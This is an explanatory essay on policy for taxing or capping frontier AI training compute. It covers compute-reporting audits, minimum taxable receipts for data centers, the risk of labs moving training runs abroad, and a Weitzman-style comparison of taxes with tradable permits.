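Chips don't record whether they are used for training or inference, so for a lab that rents, the most obvious record keeper is the cloud provider. Irwin and colleagues write that large cloud providers already collect data on how much compute customers use and whether it goes to inference or pretraining. They also think a tax on operations may be easier to audit than their own token tax. A tax on operations would still need careful definitions. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a flat charge per operation would discourage labs from using the faster 8-bit arithmetic.

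Dean and Larsen propose a database in which each company logs the chip-hours, user and purpose of every job. They think companies could cheat the basic version too easily for it to verify a slowdown, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors. If that means 6% of a lab's total compute, a large run could still fit within the error. For example, if a lab used half its compute for research and a tenth of that half for the final run, the run would take only 5% of the total.

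Some of this reporting may happen without a tax. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate compute, and says the company plans to let outside evaluators check its figures. But a tax would give labs more reason to misreport, since a lab could save $100 million by labeling a training job as inference.

### Data centers that have no sale to tax

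Wyden's tax avoids the problem of counting operations because it applies to data-center receipts. But Google has no receipts when it trains on its own chips. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff would solve this by setting a minimum taxable amount based on costs. This minimum would be the sum of part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, the year's spending on items such as rent, wages and electricity, and a profit markup typical of the technology industry. The operator would owe tax on the minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever was larger.

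Suppose a data center's equipment costs $2 billion a year, spread over its life, and its other expenses come to $500 million. With a 30% markup, its minimum receipts are $3.25 billion. A 2% tax would be $65 million, even if the company used all the compute itself and recorded no sales. (The white paper gives no exact tax rate or markup, so both are assumptions.)

The white paper suggests applying the minimum only to operators whose data-center assets cost more than $25 billion, and to any data center that provides more than half its services to a single customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on such services. Anthropic easily exceeds the $2 billion threshold, having spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. A lab spending just under $2 billion a year could still rent about 97,000 H100s all year at $2.35 an hour, enough for a dozen runs of 10^26 operations.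 The lab's cloud provider would still owe tax on its actual receipts, so this gap in the minimum matters mainly if the provider undercharges the lab, perhaps because it owns part of the lab.

During a shortage, the minimum would still favor labs that own their data centers. If the same capacity would rent for $4 billion, a cloud provider that served an outside lab would owe $80 million, while Google would owe $65 million. The tax also applies equally to an hour of training and an hour of inference, so the minimum would stop Google from escaping the tax but would not shift any more of it onto the largest runs.

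Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group that supports the proposal, warned Wyden in August about several ways to avoid the tax. A company could expand an old data center and still benefit from the exemption for equipment from before 2024, even if nearly all its receipts came from the new chips. Public Citizen also wants small operators to register with the tax authorities so that hyperscalers can't use them to avoid the tax. It suggests adding a tax on energy use, which can be metered even at a data center with no customers.

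### Moving the run to another country

Training is unusually easy to move to another country because it doesn't have to respond to customers in real time and its output is a file. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive, so a lab could train it in one country and run it in another.

Suppose a $160 million training run would cost 10% more, or $16 million, if the lab did it abroad. A 2% US tax would add only $3.2 million, so the lab would stay and pay it. A 25% tax would add $40 million, so the lab would move the run abroad, spend the extra $16 million and pay the US government nothing. The cost of moving therefore limits how much a tax can raise the price of training, and labs have the most reason to avoid the taxes high enough to slow training a lot.

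Existing data centers can't move, and building new ones abroad takes years, large amounts of power, and chips that the United States may not allow companies to export. Labs also have long contracts at home and may not want to keep a valuable model in a country they don't trust. These obstacles will be smaller in five years than they are now. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff leave open how to tax foreign data centers and want to consider how far such non-tax barriers would prevent avoidance, but they would tax data centers in space on services to American customers.

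The next table shows which activities three kinds of American tax would reach.

| Tax on | Training in the US to serve Americans | Training abroad to serve Americans | Training in the US to serve foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips imported into the US | Yes | No | Yes |
| Data centers in the US | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI services sold to Americans | Yes, through sales | Yes, through sales | No |

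A chip tariff and a data-center tax put training in the United States at a disadvantage. The tariff applies only to new chips, so it also benefits owners of existing ones. A tax on sales to Americans treats American and foreign labs alike, which makes it easier for them to pass the tax on to American customers. Irwin and colleagues prefer to tax AI where people use it, partly so that countries with no labs of their own can collect some revenue. They acknowledge that a small country might be afraid to impose such a tax, since the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies.

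A tax on sales doesn't directly raise the price of training, but a government could tax any lab that sells in its market on the computation used to train its model, wherever the training took place. For example, if a lab spent $1 billion on training and made 40% of its sales in the United States, a 20% tax would come to $80 million. Moving the run abroad wouldn't lower the bill, but American auditors would have to verify what happened in a foreign data center. A lab that kept its best model for its own research would owe nothing on it. Labs would also have a reason to raise their American prices, because selling more to Americans would increase their tax.

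Faivre and Cen suggest that countries adopt taxes together to reduce this leakage. A tax at TSMC's factories could have a similar effect, since a lab couldn't avoid it by putting its data center in a different country. But Taiwan would have to agree, and the tax would again fall mostly on people who have nothing to do with the largest runs.

### A tax or a fixed number of permits?

Instead of taxing training, a government could issue a limited number of permits, each allowing a certain amount of training compute, and let labs buy and sell them. The government would then set the total amount of compute and the labs' bids would determine the price, whereas under a tax the government sets the price and labs decide how much to train.

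Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares taxes with caps. The two have the same effect if the government knows how much labs value training. Suppose instead it knows only that the first unit of training is worth either $8 million or $12 million more than it costs, with equal probability, and that each further unit is worth $0.1 million less than the one before.

| | Labs value training less | Labs value training more |
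|---|---|---|
| No policy | 80 units | 120 units |
| Tax of $4 million per unit | 40 units | 80 units |
| 60 permits | 60 units, at $2 million per permit | 60 units, at $6 million per permit |

Both policies lead to 60 units on average. The better choice depends on how quickly the harm from training grows. Let b be the fall in the labs' value from one unit to the next, h the rise in harm from one unit to the next, and v the variance of the labs' value. Weitzman's result is then:

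**advantage of the tax = v × (b − h) ÷ (2b²)**

Here b is 0.1 and v is 4. If every unit does the same $4 million of harm, h is zero and the tax is better than the permits by $20 million on average, because labs train more when training is worth more. If the harm is $4 million at the 60th unit and rises by $0.3 million with each additional unit, the permits are better by $40 million, because the tax sometimes allows 80 units.

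A tax is therefore the better choice if each large run adds a similar amount of risk, and a cap is better if AI becomes much more dangerous beyond a certain amount of training. A cap also requires knowing roughly where that point is, and better algorithms would keep moving it.

Another argument for a cap is that the largest runs keep growing. A tax could stop that growth only if its rate kept rising steeply, and the government would have to work out each increase. Under a cap, it could issue the same number of permits each year, and their price would rise as far as necessary.

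A cap on total training does not limit the size of any one run. If permits are tradable, a single lab could buy all of them and train one enormous model. The labs with the most money would probably buy the most permits, so a cap could eliminate many smaller runs without affecting the largest. A government worried about individual runs would also need a per-run limit that labs couldn't exceed by buying more permits.

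Who bears the cost of a cap depends on how the government hands out the permits. Suppose the first unit is worth $10 million more than it costs, the average of the two cases. Without a policy, labs would train 100 units and gain $500 million. With 60 permits, each permit is worth $4 million. If the government auctions them, it collects $240 million and the labs lose $320 million, the same as under a $4 million tax. If it gives them away, it collects nothing and the labs lose only $80 million. Training falls by the same amount either way, because a lab that uses a free permit gives up the $4 million it could have got by selling it.

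Labs in a race might profit from free permits. In the earlier example of two labs competing for a $100 billion prize, a tax that cut each lab's compute from 25 units to 20 left its expected profit at $25 billion. If each lab instead received free permits for 20 units, it would still have a 50% chance of winning but would spend only $20 billion on compute, raising its expected profit to $30 billion. A new lab would have to buy permits from one of these two, and both would have a strong incentive not to sell.

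Companies can also charge customers for permits they got free. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen estimated in 2006 that German and Dutch power companies passed on 60% to 100% of the value of their carbon permits, most of which they had received free. A power company needs more permits to burn more coal, so permits affect the price of each unit of electricity it sells. But a lab wouldn't need more training permits to answer more requests, so permits would affect its prices no more directly than a training tax would.
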